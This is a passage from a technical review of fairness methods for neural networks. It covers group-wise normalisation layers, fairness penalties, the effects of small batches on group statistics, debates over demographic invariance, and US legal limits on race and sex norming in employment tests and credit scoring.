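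Lu, Li and colleagues reason that the frozen part cannot pick up new shortcuts from unbalanced deepfake data, so any new shortcut must enter through the small part. To isolate what this part contributes, they run each training image through the network a second time with the frozen part set to zero. Let μ(y, g) be the mean of the resulting features over images of group g with label y, and let μ(y) be the average of the six group means for that label. The penalty is

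Σ over labels y and groups g of ‖μ(y, g) − μ(y)‖²

It therefore compares real faces only with real faces, and fakes only with fakes. A second penalty splits the feature maps into coarse and fine spatial patterns, then reduces differences between groups in the average strength of each pattern, concentrating on the patterns where the groups differ most.

The table combines an ablation with a comparison of other penalties on the same backbone. Each cell gives AUC in percent, then the false positive disparity. The disparity is the sum of the distances between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, in percentage points, so lower is better.

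| Version | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 78.52 / 19.61 | 84.22 / 19.37 | 65.08 / 52.04 |
| With a fairness penalty on predictions | 78.43 / 18.92 | 84.11 / 18.57 | 64.91 / 50.82 |
| With an adversarial penalty | 77.88 / 18.23 | 83.62 / 18.08 | 64.23 / 49.71 |
| With mean alignment of the full features | 78.82 / 18.03 | 84.43 / 17.82 | 66.02 / 49.24 |
| With mean alignment of the small part | 79.08 / 15.31 | 84.77 / 16.83 | 65.24 / 45.58 |
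| With the spatial penalty | 79.43 / 14.87 | 85.04 / 16.37 | 65.43 / 44.76 |
| FairReL without class conditioning | 77.28 / 11.64 | 83.03 / 14.37 | 62.54 / 40.08 |
| FairReL | 80.64 / 10.12 | 86.13 / 13.55 | 66.34 / 38.36 |

Dropping class conditioning, so that the penalty compares all of a group's images together, lowered AUC by 3.1 to 3.8 points. This left the detector worse at telling real faces from fakes than the backbone with no fairness method. The drop is much larger than the variation between training runs, which was at most 0.4 points for FairReL. Disparity rose by less than 2 points, so the unconditioned version was still much fairer than the backbone.

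Lu, Li and colleagues explain that conditioning prevents the penalty from pulling real and fake images together. Without conditioning, this could happen even if all groups had the same base rate overall, because each batch contains only 10 to 12 images per group. If half of all images are fake, the share of fakes in a group varies between batches with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The groups' means then differ partly because of the labels, and an unconditioned penalty acts to reduce that difference.

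The ablation doesn't entirely fit this explanation. It appears to list the version that aligns only the small part as unconditioned too, yet that version's AUC was slightly higher than the backbone's. The harm may therefore depend on how the two penalties interact.

In the same-backbone comparison, the three more conventional penalties reduced disparity on Celeb-DF by 0.7 to 1.6 points, while FairReL reduced it by 9.5. The adversarial penalty also lowered AUC on every dataset. FairReL has the advantage of combining two penalties, but aligning the small part alone still cut disparity by 4.3 points, so the choice of features to align seems to matter a good deal.

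The Celeb-DF disparity figures are fragile, though, because the measure gives every group equal weight and only 30 of the 87,213 test images show Black women. About 93% show white men. DFDC has at least 1,900 images of each group, and FairReL reduced disparity there by about a quarter.

### The case against demographic invariance

There is good reason to worry about models that encode group membership. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a chest X-ray model underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients, and that its disparities were larger than those of radiologists. The model also encoded far more information about race than radiologists could detect.

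Petersen and colleagues argue that hiding group information is the wrong goal. They consider demographic invariance, which requires features to have the same distribution in every group, either overall or within each true label. This requirement is stricter than matching means and variances, but their objections are also relevant to normalisation layers.

Their first objection is that when base rates differ, a network cannot predict accurately without revealing information about group membership. If a disease affects 75% of group A and 25% of group B, and the groups are equally large, the correct diagnosis alone identifies the group for 75% of people. With five such diseases that occur independently within each group, the diagnoses together identify the group for about 90% of people.

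Matching within each label allows for different base rates but ignores differences among people who share a label. In the running example, the people with positive labels have values of 4, 6 and 8 in A and a single value of 4 in B. Aligning their means would give the 4 in B the same normalised value as the 6 in A. If the feature measures the severity of a disease, the detector would no longer distinguish a mild case in B from a moderate case in A.

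Class-conditional invariance also conflicts with calibration. Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. If the base rate is 75% in one group and 25% in the other, 92% of positive results are correct in the first group but only 57% in the second. A doctor who interprets a positive result the same way in both groups will misjudge the risk in at least one of them.

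Petersen and colleagues add that invariance can require unequal treatment, because the network may have to encode similar people differently to make their groups match. Group-wise standardisation does this explicitly by giving the two people with a raw value of 4 different standardised values. Petersen and colleagues also point out that equal error rates do not require equal feature distributions, so one can pursue equal error rates directly.

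*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, a 2026 follow-up by the same group with new co-authors, tested the argument on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. Most well-known methods failed to remove group information, so the experiments relied on one that largely succeeded. The results for three of the tabular datasets follow, with AUC first, then the demographic parity and equalised odds gaps.

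| Features | Adult | Dutch census | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.89 / 0.40 / 0.28 | 0.90 / 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.85 / 0.43 / 0.20 |
| Matched overall | 0.79 / 0.04 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.01 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.05 / 0.28 |
| Matched within each label | 0.86 / 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.85 / 0.40 / 0.28 |

Matching overall nearly closed the demographic parity gap but widened the equalised odds gap and greatly reduced AUC. Matching within each label reduced AUC only slightly and narrowed the equalised odds gap on two datasets, but widened it on the third. As expected, it also widened the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions that were correct, from 0.18 to 0.40 on Adult.

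The paper also proves that class-conditional invariance still holds when a group's base rate changes, as long as the distribution of features among people with the same label and group stays the same. Overall invariance generally fails after such a change. A layer with fixed group means has the same weakness, because a disease that becomes more common in one group will move that group's true mean away from the stored one.

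### When removing group information helps

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) explains why the choice of test data matters. Removing group information makes a difference only if an ordinary model would have used that information. A well-trained model uses it only if it helps predict the label, in which case it helps equally on new data from the same source. On such data, removing it therefore either changes nothing or loses useful information. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) presents the same result.

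Jones and colleagues tested this with adversarial training on eleven combinations of medical image dataset and sensitive attribute. When training and test images came from the same source, removing group information never clearly improved accuracy for either group. They then biased the training data against one group in three ways and tested on unbiased data. Removal improved accuracy for that group when they corrupted its images, provided the network could easily tell the groups apart. It helped little when they changed the group's base rate or its labels. Image corruption is the closest of the three to the measurement model above, in which the group changes how a trait appears but not the trait itself.

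The best argument for invariance comes from tests at hospitals outside the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five datasets from elsewhere. They measured fairness by the gaps between groups in the error rates that lead to missed diagnoses. Choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston was a poor way to find one that was fair elsewhere, and it worked better to choose the model whose features revealed the least about group membership. Among the training methods, adversarial removal of group information had the smallest average gaps at the new sites.

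These results fit the theory of Jones and colleagues, because a shortcut that works in one hospital may fail in another, but they do not show that complete invariance is desirable. In Boston, models with smaller error gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. The 2026 follow-up suggests that earlier methods helped because they removed group information only partly, which discouraged shortcuts without erasing all the useful information. Petersen and colleagues had already accepted that such mild pressure might help.

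Yang and colleagues add that some attributes are direct causes of disease, as sex is for breast cancer. They say a model's reliance on such an attribute should match its true causal effect. Group-wise standardisation cannot be adjusted to do this, because it always removes the whole difference in means. FairNorm's parameter α(g) controls how much of a group's mean the layer removes, but training chooses its value to lower the loss, so the model's reliance on the attribute may still not match the causal effect.

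## Estimating group statistics from small batches

A layer can remove only the group difference it measures, and during training it measures that difference from one batch at a time. The average of n people's values typically misses the true mean by 1/√n standard deviations. Ordinary batch normalisation averages over the whole batch, but a group-wise layer averages over only the members of each group in the batch, so its estimates are noisier, and they are noisiest for the smallest group.

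| Batch size | Error for the whole batch | Error for a group of 50% | Error for a group of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

A group that makes up 10% of a batch of 64 has about six members, so the estimate of its mean is typically off by about 0.4 standard deviations. Someone in this group whose true standardised value is 1 could easily get 0.6 in one batch and 1.4 in the next. The estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about 30% if the values follow a bell curve. In image networks, each mean also averages over positions, but positions in the same picture resemble each other, so extra positions reduce the error less than extra people would.

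Group statistics may come from fewer images than a paper's reported batch size suggests. In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, Wu and Johnson (2021) point out that standard software computes the statistics separately on each processor. *FairAdaBN* used batches of 128 images and eight processors. If each processor normalised its own 16 images, only about five of them showed dark skin, and the error was about 0.46 instead of the 0.16 for the full batch.

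### Groups with one or two members in the batch

If a batch contains only one member of a group, that member's values are also the group's means, so the layer outputs 0 for every feature. If it contains two members with different values for a feature, the layer always outputs −1 and +1. In the running example, if a batch contained only the 6 and the 8 from group A, the layer would turn the 6 into −1, even though 6 is above the group's true mean of 5. With all four members present, the 6 would become 0.45. A batch with only the 2 and the 8 would also give −1 and +1.

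When a group has only two members in a batch, the earlier layers learn almost nothing from them through the normalised features. A small change to either member's value leaves the outputs at −1 and +1, so the derivative used in training is zero, apart from the tiny effect of ε. With random batches of 64, a group that makes up 10% of the data has two members or fewer in about 4% of batches, and a group that makes up 5% has so few in about 37%.

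Normalisation in the convolutional layers of *FairAdaBN* averages over positions as well as images. If a group has only one image in the batch, that image keeps its spatial pattern but loses its own mean and spread in every channel, as it would under instance normalisation. The larger group still gets something close to batch normalisation, so the two groups effectively pass through different kinds of layer.

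### Intersections of attributes

Combining attributes shrinks the groups quickly. If two independent attributes each have a 10% minority, only 1% of people belong to both minorities, which is an average of 0.64 people in a batch of 64. Matching the groups within each true label would divide them again.

Real datasets can be far more unbalanced. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1.3 million training images in six groups, defined by gender and skin tone. The largest group, women with medium skin, has about 485,000 images, and the smallest, men with light skin, has about 4,600. With random batches of 32, the paper's batch size, only one batch in nine would contain anyone from the smallest group. About 90% of that group's images would be the only one from the group in their batch, and group-wise standardisation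 would turn them into zeros.

### Choosing who is in the batch

Ezeakunne and colleagues use a method without a normalisation layer, but it also needs every group in the batch, so they sample all six groups equally often. This gives each group about five images per batch, which still leaves an error of about 0.43 standard deviations in the estimate of a group's mean.

With balanced sampling, each image from the smallest group appears about 160 times on average over the full training run, compared with about 1.5 times for the largest group. The network could memorise the repeated faces, although random flips and colour changes reduce this risk. Balanced sampling also gives small groups more weight in the loss, so any gain in fairness may come from this reweighting, which was responsible for most of the improvement in DAID, the deepfake detector with six groups.

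Balanced sampling can harm Metadata Normalization. Lu and colleagues, in an experiment with brain scans, built each batch from ten people per diagnosis in each study. The smallest study made up a quarter of each batch but only about a tenth of all the scans. With one column per study, their formula would subtract roughly 2.4 times that study's mean, unless they computed the matrix in advance for the same sampling proportions.

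The mix of groups in a batch can't be controlled at deployment. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* addresses this with an output layer that limits the gap between the groups' average predictions in each batch. This constraint is too restrictive for small batches, so the paper offers a running correction, which gets stronger after a batch with too large a gap and weaker after a batch with a small one. Over many batches, the average gap per batch settles at or below the chosen limit.

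### Larger batches

Halving the error in a group's estimated statistics takes four times as many examples from that group. A group that makes up 10% of the data needs a batch of 640 to match the accuracy that ordinary batch normalisation gets with a batch of 64, and the smallest group of deepfake images would need a batch of about 18,000.

Memory usually limits the batch size. Shah and colleagues could fit at most 128 brain scans in a batch, and Vento and colleagues could fit 240, but Metadata Normalization came close to removing the unwanted variable in its artificial task only with batches of 1,000 or more. If several processors are available, software can help by pooling their statistics. Large batches are also commonly imitated by adding up the gradients of several small ones before each update, but this does not help because the layer still normalises each small batch separately.

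### Averages over many batches

Running statistics are a cheaper way to use more people. For each group, the layer could keep

running mean(g) ← 0.9 · running mean(g) + 0.1 · batch mean(g)

If the weights did not change, this average would be as precise as the mean of 19 separate batches. With six people per batch, the error would fall from 0.4 to about 0.09 standard deviations.

The weights change during training, so the running average mixes features from older versions of the network. Wu and Johnson found that early in training, the running mean of a feature was often outside the range of the current batch means. This lag would be worse for a rare group, because if a group appears in one batch in nine, its last ten appearances span about 90 batches. Its running variance can also be badly wrong, because a group with only one member in a batch always has a variance of 0 within that batch.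 The correct calculation adds the variation between the batch means.

Wu and Johnson recommend recomputing the statistics once the weights are fixed, by passing more training examples through the network. They needed only 1,000 to 10,000 images, and estimate that doing this after every pass through the training data would add about 0.5% to the computation used for training. For a group-wise layer, the same method would need at least 1,000 people from each group, and some groups have fewer than that in the entire dataset. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) found that its own method and existing ones gave highly variable accuracy and fairness for small groups, and it had too few American Indian and Alaska Native patients to study them at all.

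### The mismatch between training and use

More accurate group statistics at deployment do not undo the effects of training with small batches. If a group usually had two members per batch, the later layers learned from values of −1 and +1 for that group, but with accurate statistics they will receive values such as 0.3 or 2.5.

Wu and Johnson measured this effect for ordinary batch normalisation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network trained with statistics from 32 images at a time had an error rate of 23.5%. With statistics from two images at a time, the rate was 35.5% using running statistics and 32.0% after recomputing them. They also trained a network with two images at a time for 80 passes through the data, then fixed the statistics for the last 20 passes so that the network could adapt to them. The error rate was then 25.2%.

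Fixing the statistics late in training should help a group-wise layer in the same way, but it has a drawback for fairness. While the layer recomputes a group's mean, it cancels any shift that the earlier layers give to that group. Once the mean is fixed, the layer no longer removes new shifts, so further training can make the groups differ again.

The mismatch is most damaging when either training or deployment uses separate statistics for each group and the other uses shared statistics. Wu and Johnson tested this in an object detector that applies the same layers to features at five scales, which stand in for groups. Average precision was 39.1 when training and deployment both used separate statistics for each scale, and also when both used shared statistics. It fell to 34.1 with separate statistics in training and shared ones in deployment, and to 2.1 with shared statistics in training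 and separate ones in deployment. Pandey and colleagues avoid running statistics by switching GroupMixNorm off at deployment, but the later layers then receive features whose means are no longer matched across groups.

### Shrinking small groups towards everyone

Statisticians often stabilise the estimate for a small group by pulling it towards the overall average. A layer could use

blended mean(g) = w · mean(g) + (1 − w) · mean of everyone, with w = n / (n + k)

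Here n is the number of group members in the batch, and k sets the strength of the pull. With k = 10, a group of 100 keeps 91% of its own mean and a group of six keeps 38%. A lone member no longer automatically becomes 0.

However, with shrinkage the layer removes less of the difference between groups. For the group of six, 62% of the distance between its batch mean and the overall mean would remain. Shrinkage therefore removes most of the correction for the groups that are hardest to measure. None of the fairness layers described so far uses it, so nobody seems to know whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

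Shrinkage has shown encouraging results in ordinary normalisation, which is a different problem from estimating group statistics. Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu (2023), in *Improving Normalization with the James-Stein Estimator*, shrink the means and variances of all the channels towards zero. This raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 76.1% to 77.2% on ImageNet, and they report that their version is less sensitive to batch size. According to *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025), the benefit should be greatest when batches are small or values vary widely. However, Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu's formula sets the amount of shrinkage from how much the means differ between channels and does not include the number of examples, so applying it to each group would not automatically shrink the statistics of small groups more.

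### Penalties have the same problem

*FairNVT* estimates group statistics for its loss, though it has no group-wise normalisation layer. Its fairness penalty is the absolute difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities in a batch. The paper tested three batch sizes on two tasks using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network detected smiles in one task, with sex as the sensitive attribute (groups split 57% to 43%), and big noses in the other, with age as the sensitive attribute (77% to 23%).

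| Task | Batch size | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, by sex | 256 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| | 128 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| | 64 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| Big nose, by age | 256 | 83.4 | 71.5 | 22.9 | 11.1 |
| | 128 | 82.0 | 70.7 | 12.3 | 3.4 |
| | 64 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 14.8 | 4.1 |

Results for the balanced attribute were stable, but for the unbalanced one, accuracy fell by 1.9 points and both gaps narrowed considerably. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with and without a big nose, hardly changed, so the network probably became better at recognising the rarer label and worse at the common one. The paper suggests that the predictions moved closer to random guessing, but that would have pulled balanced accuracy towards 50%.

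The imbalance between the groups is also a weaker explanation than it looks. If the predictions are equally spread out in both tasks, the measured gap is noisier for smiles with batches of 64 (a standard error of 0.25 standard deviations) than for noses with batches of 128 (0.21). Yet accuracy at these sizes was only 0.5 points lower than with batches of 256 for smiles, compared with 1.4 points lower for noses. Because the two tasks differ in difficulty as well as in the attribute, a fair test would vary the group shares within one task.

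Noise makes such a penalty larger on average as well as more variable, because an absolute difference cannot be negative and so chance differences do not cancel out. In a batch of 64 with a 77% to 23% split, a model that treated both groups identically would still have an average measured gap of about 0.24 standard deviations of its predictions. Training can reduce this part of the penalty only by making everyone's predictions more alike, which can reduce accuracy. Adding up gradients over several small batches does not fix this, because the absolute difference is still calculated separately for each batch.

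Other work on penalties recommends large batches. *fairret* (2023) found that the average penalty over batches of about 1,024 closely matched its value on all 39,133 test examples, but that it became mostly meaningless in very small batches. The paper used batches of 4,096 to be safe. *MIFair* (2026) also requires batches large enough to represent every subgroup. However, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) varied the batch size from 32 to 1,024 on seven datasets and found only small, inconsistent effects on fairness. The reason to avoid small batches therefore applies specifically to methods that estimate statistics for each group.

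### Why transformers need an added layer

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image models, normally use layer normalisation. It computes a mean and a standard deviation over the features of a single example, so it works the same way at any batch size. Because it never averages over people, there are no group statistics to adjust. *FairAdaBN* replaces a network's batch normalisation layers, which a standard transformer does not have.

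Layer normalisation does not remove group differences by itself. If people in group A have the features (3, 1) and people in group B have (1, 3), layer normalisation turns these into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are just as easy to tell apart. Giving each group its own scale and shift parameters would not equalise the group means either.

Shah and colleagues argue that a layer that compares people by gathering statistics from the whole batch would slow a transformer considerably, because transformers process the examples in a batch in parallel. Their recursive regression instead carries its estimates forward from one example to the next. In a continual version of their artificial task, it reduced the average gap between a vision transformer's accuracy and the ceiling from 11.0 to 6.1 percentage points.

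A transformer was also trained to classify brain scans as Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or healthy control, with age and sex as the metadata. The squared distance correlation between features and metadata fell from 0.25 to 0.09 for people with Alzheimer's disease and from 0.20 to 0.05 for controls, while accuracy fell slightly. The ordinary transformer's 0.25 had a standard deviation of 0.22, so the size of the improvement for Alzheimer's disease is uncertain.

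## Using the layer when a person's group is unknown or may not be used

Some fairness layers need a person's group every time the model makes a decision, while others need it only during training.

| Design | Needed in training | Needed at the moment of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain group-wise standardisation | Group | Group |
| FairAdaBN and FairNorm | Group | Group |
| Metadata Normalization | Metadata, plus the true label in one version | Metadata |
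| GroupMixNorm | Group | Neither |

*FairAdaBN* lists the need to know a person's group as a limitation, but says this attribute might be easy to obtain in practice. When a dataset lacks metadata, Lu and colleagues suggest extracting it with off-the-shelf models, which means relying on another model's estimates.

### Wrong, guessed and missing labels

If a deployed model standardises one feature with the group statistics of the running example, a raw value of 4 becomes −0.45 under group A and 1.34 under group B. Entering the wrong group on a form therefore shifts that person's standardised value by 1.79. The table shows the effect on everyone.

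| | Values | With the right label | With the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.45, 1.34, 3.13, 4.92 |
| Group B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.79, −1.34, −0.89, −0.45 |

A cut-off of 0 accepts two people from each group when the labels are right, but three from A and nobody from B when they are wrong. Labelling mistakes therefore bring back the original difference between the groups.

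Even a modest error rate does a lot of damage. Take two equally large groups and suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong at random, both in training and in use. A layer that subtracts group means then leaves

1 − (1 − 2e)²

of the difference between the true groups' means. That is 36% when one label in ten is wrong and 64% when one in five is wrong. The errors count twice because they pull the two recorded means together and also cause some people to get the wrong mean. If the training labels are right and only the deployment labels contain errors, the remaining share is 2e, or 20% when one label in ten is wrong.

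A model that guesses the group tends to misclassify people who resemble the other group. In group B, the rule "above the overall average means A" misclassifies only the person with a 4, the highest value in the group. The layer then gives this person −0.45 and the person with a 3 gets 0.45, so the member of B who most resembles group A ends up below someone who started with a lower value.

People may also misreport their group on purpose. In the 1980s, US employment agencies scored a job test separately by race, and the National Academies warned in *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* that some applicants might claim minority status at the agency to get a better score and then not mention it at work. In the running example, a person from A with a 4 would gain 1.79 by misreporting their group.

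If a person's group is unknown, the model could normalise their value with each group's statistics and average the two results. For a raw value of 4 and even odds of belonging to either group, this gives 0.45. But using the same average for everyone would apply one straight-line function to all raw values, leaving the groups as far apart as before relative to their spread. Normalising with the statistics of the whole population has the same effect.

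### The case for using the group openly

GroupMixNorm avoids these problems at deployment, but it still uses group labels in training. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) criticise methods that use the sensitive attribute in training but not when making decisions. These methods are meant to reduce impact disparity, where outcomes differ between groups, without treatment disparity, where a model formally treats members of different groups differently. GroupMixNorm appeared later but is a method of this kind.

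Their main theorem is that separate cut-offs for each group are the most accurate way to reduce the difference in acceptance rates. Let p be the probability that a person has a positive label, given their features and group. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone with p of at least 0.5. To narrow the gap, the model has to accept more people from one group or fewer from the other, and each change lowers expected accuracy. Accepting someone with p = 0.45 lowers the probability of a correct decision from 0.55 to 0.45, a loss of 0.10. For someone with p = 0.20, the loss is 0.60. The changes that reduce accuracy least are always those closest to the cut-off, and making them amounts to moving each group's cut-off.

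A model that isn't given a person's group can adjust its decisions only through the person's other features. If those features reveal the group exactly, a flexible enough model can reconstruct it and apply a separate cut-off to each group. Lipton and colleagues argue that this should be no less legally suspect than using the group directly. If the features reveal the group only in part, the model favours people whose features resemble those of the disadvantaged group.

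They illustrate this with 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers hired on experience alone, and women averaged about 5 years of it, compared with 11 for men. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. (The printed formulas give the longer hair and the extra experience to the same sex, presumably by mistake.) A fairness constraint that could not use sex when deciding whom to hire nearly equalised the hiring rates, but it did so by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women with at least 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and helped some long-haired men.

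GroupMixNorm could produce the same pattern, though nobody seems to have tested this. A network can keep the layer's random shifts from harming its predictions by combining features whose group differences cancel. In the hiring example, the sexes differ on average by 9.7 units of hair length and 6 years of experience. A score that counted each unit of hair length as 0.62 years of experience would have the same average for both sexes.

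By contrast, subtracting group means just before a linear output is close to what Lipton and colleagues recommend. With weights w and a shared cut-off c, the rule

w·(x − μ(g)) > c

is the same as

w·x > c + w·μ(g)

so each group has its own cut-off on the original score. In the running example, a shared cut-off of 0 means a raw cut-off of 5 in group A and 2.5 in group B. But the theorem doesn't show that these particular cut-offs are the best ones, because the group means determine them. Dividing by each group's standard deviation also changes how much each feature counts in each group, which can alter the ranking within a group.

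Lipton and colleagues compared separate cut-offs with one group-blind method. When predicting high income from census data, women's rate of positive predictions was 31% of men's with an ordinary model and 29% with the group-blind method. Separate cut-offs raised it to 52.9% at the same accuracy. Another test used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme, with some admitted women's labels changed to rejections to simulate past discrimination. The group-blind method then changed 43 students' admissions to rejections, including those of five women whose other features the model associated with men.

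Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that separate cut-offs are also difficult to use in practice, because the theorem assumes that p is known exactly, and p is hard to estimate when a group is small or unrepresentative.

### The case against

The theorem compares ways of equalising acceptance rates, so it is not an argument against someone who rejects that aim. On the opposing view, fairness means treating people with the same qualifications the same way, whatever their group. Group-wise standardisation violates this because it treats the two people with a 4 differently. Lipton and colleagues accept that open treatment disparity may look like discrimination in some settings, and mention US universities' treatment of Asian applicants.

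The job test used by employment agencies caused the same dispute. Agencies converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or other), which removed the average differences between groups. For one family of jobs, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70. According to the National Academies, the critics included William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of civil rights at the Justice Department, who considered the practice intentional racial discrimination.

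The National Academies committee used a study of 136 carpenters to explain why the question is hard. The carpenters were already employed, so their supervisors could rate their work.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| People who passed the test but worked poorly | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The first row shows a large equal opportunity gap, since the test would have screened out half of the good black carpenters. The second row shows a difference in the opposite direction, because a pass was a less reliable sign of good work for black carpenters. Lowering their pass mark would shrink the first difference and probably widen the second. The committee noted that all this depends on the supervisors' ratings being valid. It recommended continuing some form of score adjustment, because the errors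 of an imperfect test should not fall most heavily on groups already harmed by discrimination.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues against group-blind methods, as Lipton and colleagues do, but it also objects to minimising a measured gap without considering its cause or the correction's long-term effects. This objection applies equally to a layer that uses the group openly.

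### Separate experts for each group

A recent design accepts different treatment from the start. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, train a network to make the groups easier to tell apart, which is the opposite of what a normalisation layer is for. Their method, FairSDE, has three steps:

1. It trains features that reveal the group, pulling people with the same group and label together and pushing the other combinations away.
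2. It fits a separate classifier to each group, which together with these features forms that group's "expert".
3. On validation data, it compares each expert with an ordinary model trained on everyone, and uses the expert only if the group does not lose by it.

The aim is to improve fairness without making any group worse off than under the ordinary model. Tan and colleagues justify using group labels by pointing out that doctors routinely take age, sex and ethnicity into account. The table gives some of their results on skin lesions and glaucoma, averaged over three runs, with the overall AUC first and then the AUC of the worst-served group.

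| Method | Skin lesions, by age | Glaucoma, by race |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84.10 / 75.13 | 82.59 / 78.13 |
| Adversarial training | 82.85 / 72.88 | 82.54 / 78.25 |
| Fair Identity Normalization | 83.25 / 73.78 | 82.23 / 76.52 |
| Separate classifiers on shared features | 83.91 / 73.73 | 84.81 / 80.44 |
| FairSDE | 84.62 / 76.03 | 82.83 / 78.61 |

FairSDE improved on the ordinary model in both columns, but by less than one point each time. The AUC gap between the age groups fell from 13.05 to 12.17 points. Separate classifiers on shared features did better than the ordinary model on the glaucoma data, where the racial groups are equally large, and worse on the skin data, where the age groups are unbalanced.

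The row for Fair Identity Normalization shows that the layer lowered AUC for the worst-served group by 1.61 points in Tan and colleagues' tests. Its designers reported a gain for Black patients on the same glaucoma dataset, so the benefit seems to depend on the set-up.

The promise of no harm holds only on average. In one glaucoma run with sex as the attribute, FairSDE chose an expert that scored 83.66 on one group's test data, where the ordinary model scored 83.80. Such errors can happen because FairSDE chooses experts using validation data, and Tan and colleagues warn that the choice may fail if the population changes. FairSDE also requires a person's group to be known when the decision is made, but it keeps the ordinary model, which could be used for people whose group is unknown.

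### Employment tests in US law

The Labor Department had already suspended the adjustment of job applicants' test scores by race when the U.S. Congress outlawed it in the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*. About 30 state agencies were using the test on roughly 600,000 people a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. Section 106 of the Act makes it unlawful for employers to adjust the scores of, "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the ..." employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers selection and referral for both hiring and promotion.

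Under section 105 of the same Act, applicants can challenge a neutral test that has unequal effects, and the employer must then show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An employer whose test produces a large gap therefore has a legal reason to narrow it, but may not adjust scores by group to do so.

A federal appeals court later described the banned practice, "race norming", as altering test scores so that every race has the same mean (Posner, 2001, *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*). If black candidates averaged 100 and white candidates 110, raising the black average to 110 would be unlawful. An employer that applied group-wise standardisation by race directly to hiring test scores would be doing this, and would also equalise the spread.

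The comparison with a layer inside a network is only an analogy, because Section 106 covers scores and results, and none of the court decisions discussed here concerns hidden features. A court would have to decide whether a hidden feature is part of a test result, and whether a model "alters" a score that nobody ever saw in another form. GroupMixNorm is further from the statute's text because it does not change anyone's score when a decision is made. But Posner also considered banding, where an employer treats similar scores as equal, and wrote that it would become race norming if its purpose were to make lower black scores seem higher. By that reasoning, a method's purpose could matter even if the method never uses race when a decision is made.

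For sex, the courts have allowed more than the wording suggests. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14. It set each minimum one standard deviation below the average for that sex in a trial with 258 men and 64 women. This is the same as standardising scores within each sex and applying a shared cut-off of −1. About 84% of each sex reached the minimum. Jay Bauer, who managed 29 push-ups in his final attempt, sued and won in the first court, which reasoned that a woman with his result would have passed.

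The appeals court set that judgment aside. King (2016), in *Jay Bauer v. Loretta Lynch*, held that fitness standards may differ between the sexes if they reflect physiological differences, require the same level of fitness and are equally hard for both to meet. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the FBI's test met these conditions. Its reasoning matches the measurement model that justifies group-wise standardisation, in which push-ups measure the same underlying fitness on a different scale for each sex. The opinion does not extend this to race.

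Levin (2018), in *Gender-Normed Physical-Ability Tests Under Title VII*, argues that the court was wrong. The statute's text prohibits different cut-offs by sex, and the "equal burden" test came from cases about grooming and appearance. Levin thinks employers should have to prove that different cut-offs are a genuine requirement of the job. Otherwise, separate standards let them keep tests that have little to do with the work and favour traditionally male strengths.

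### Credit and the EU AI Act

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, except where the law permits it. It also limits when lenders may ask for this information, with exceptions such as monitoring mortgage lending. These rules are an obstacle to using a layer that needs an applicant's sex to score a loan. GroupMixNorm needs such labels only during training, and it is less clear whether that counts as considering them.

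Under a separate rule for age, a statistically sound credit-scoring system may use an applicant's age, provided that being 62 or older does not count against them. Standardising by age group could conflict with this rule. If older people have longer credit histories on average, the layer would give an older applicant a lower value than a younger one with an equally long history.

In November 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to end liability under Regulation B for neutral rules with unequal effects. This weakens the legal incentive to narrow gaps in lending, but it does not make race or sex a permitted input.

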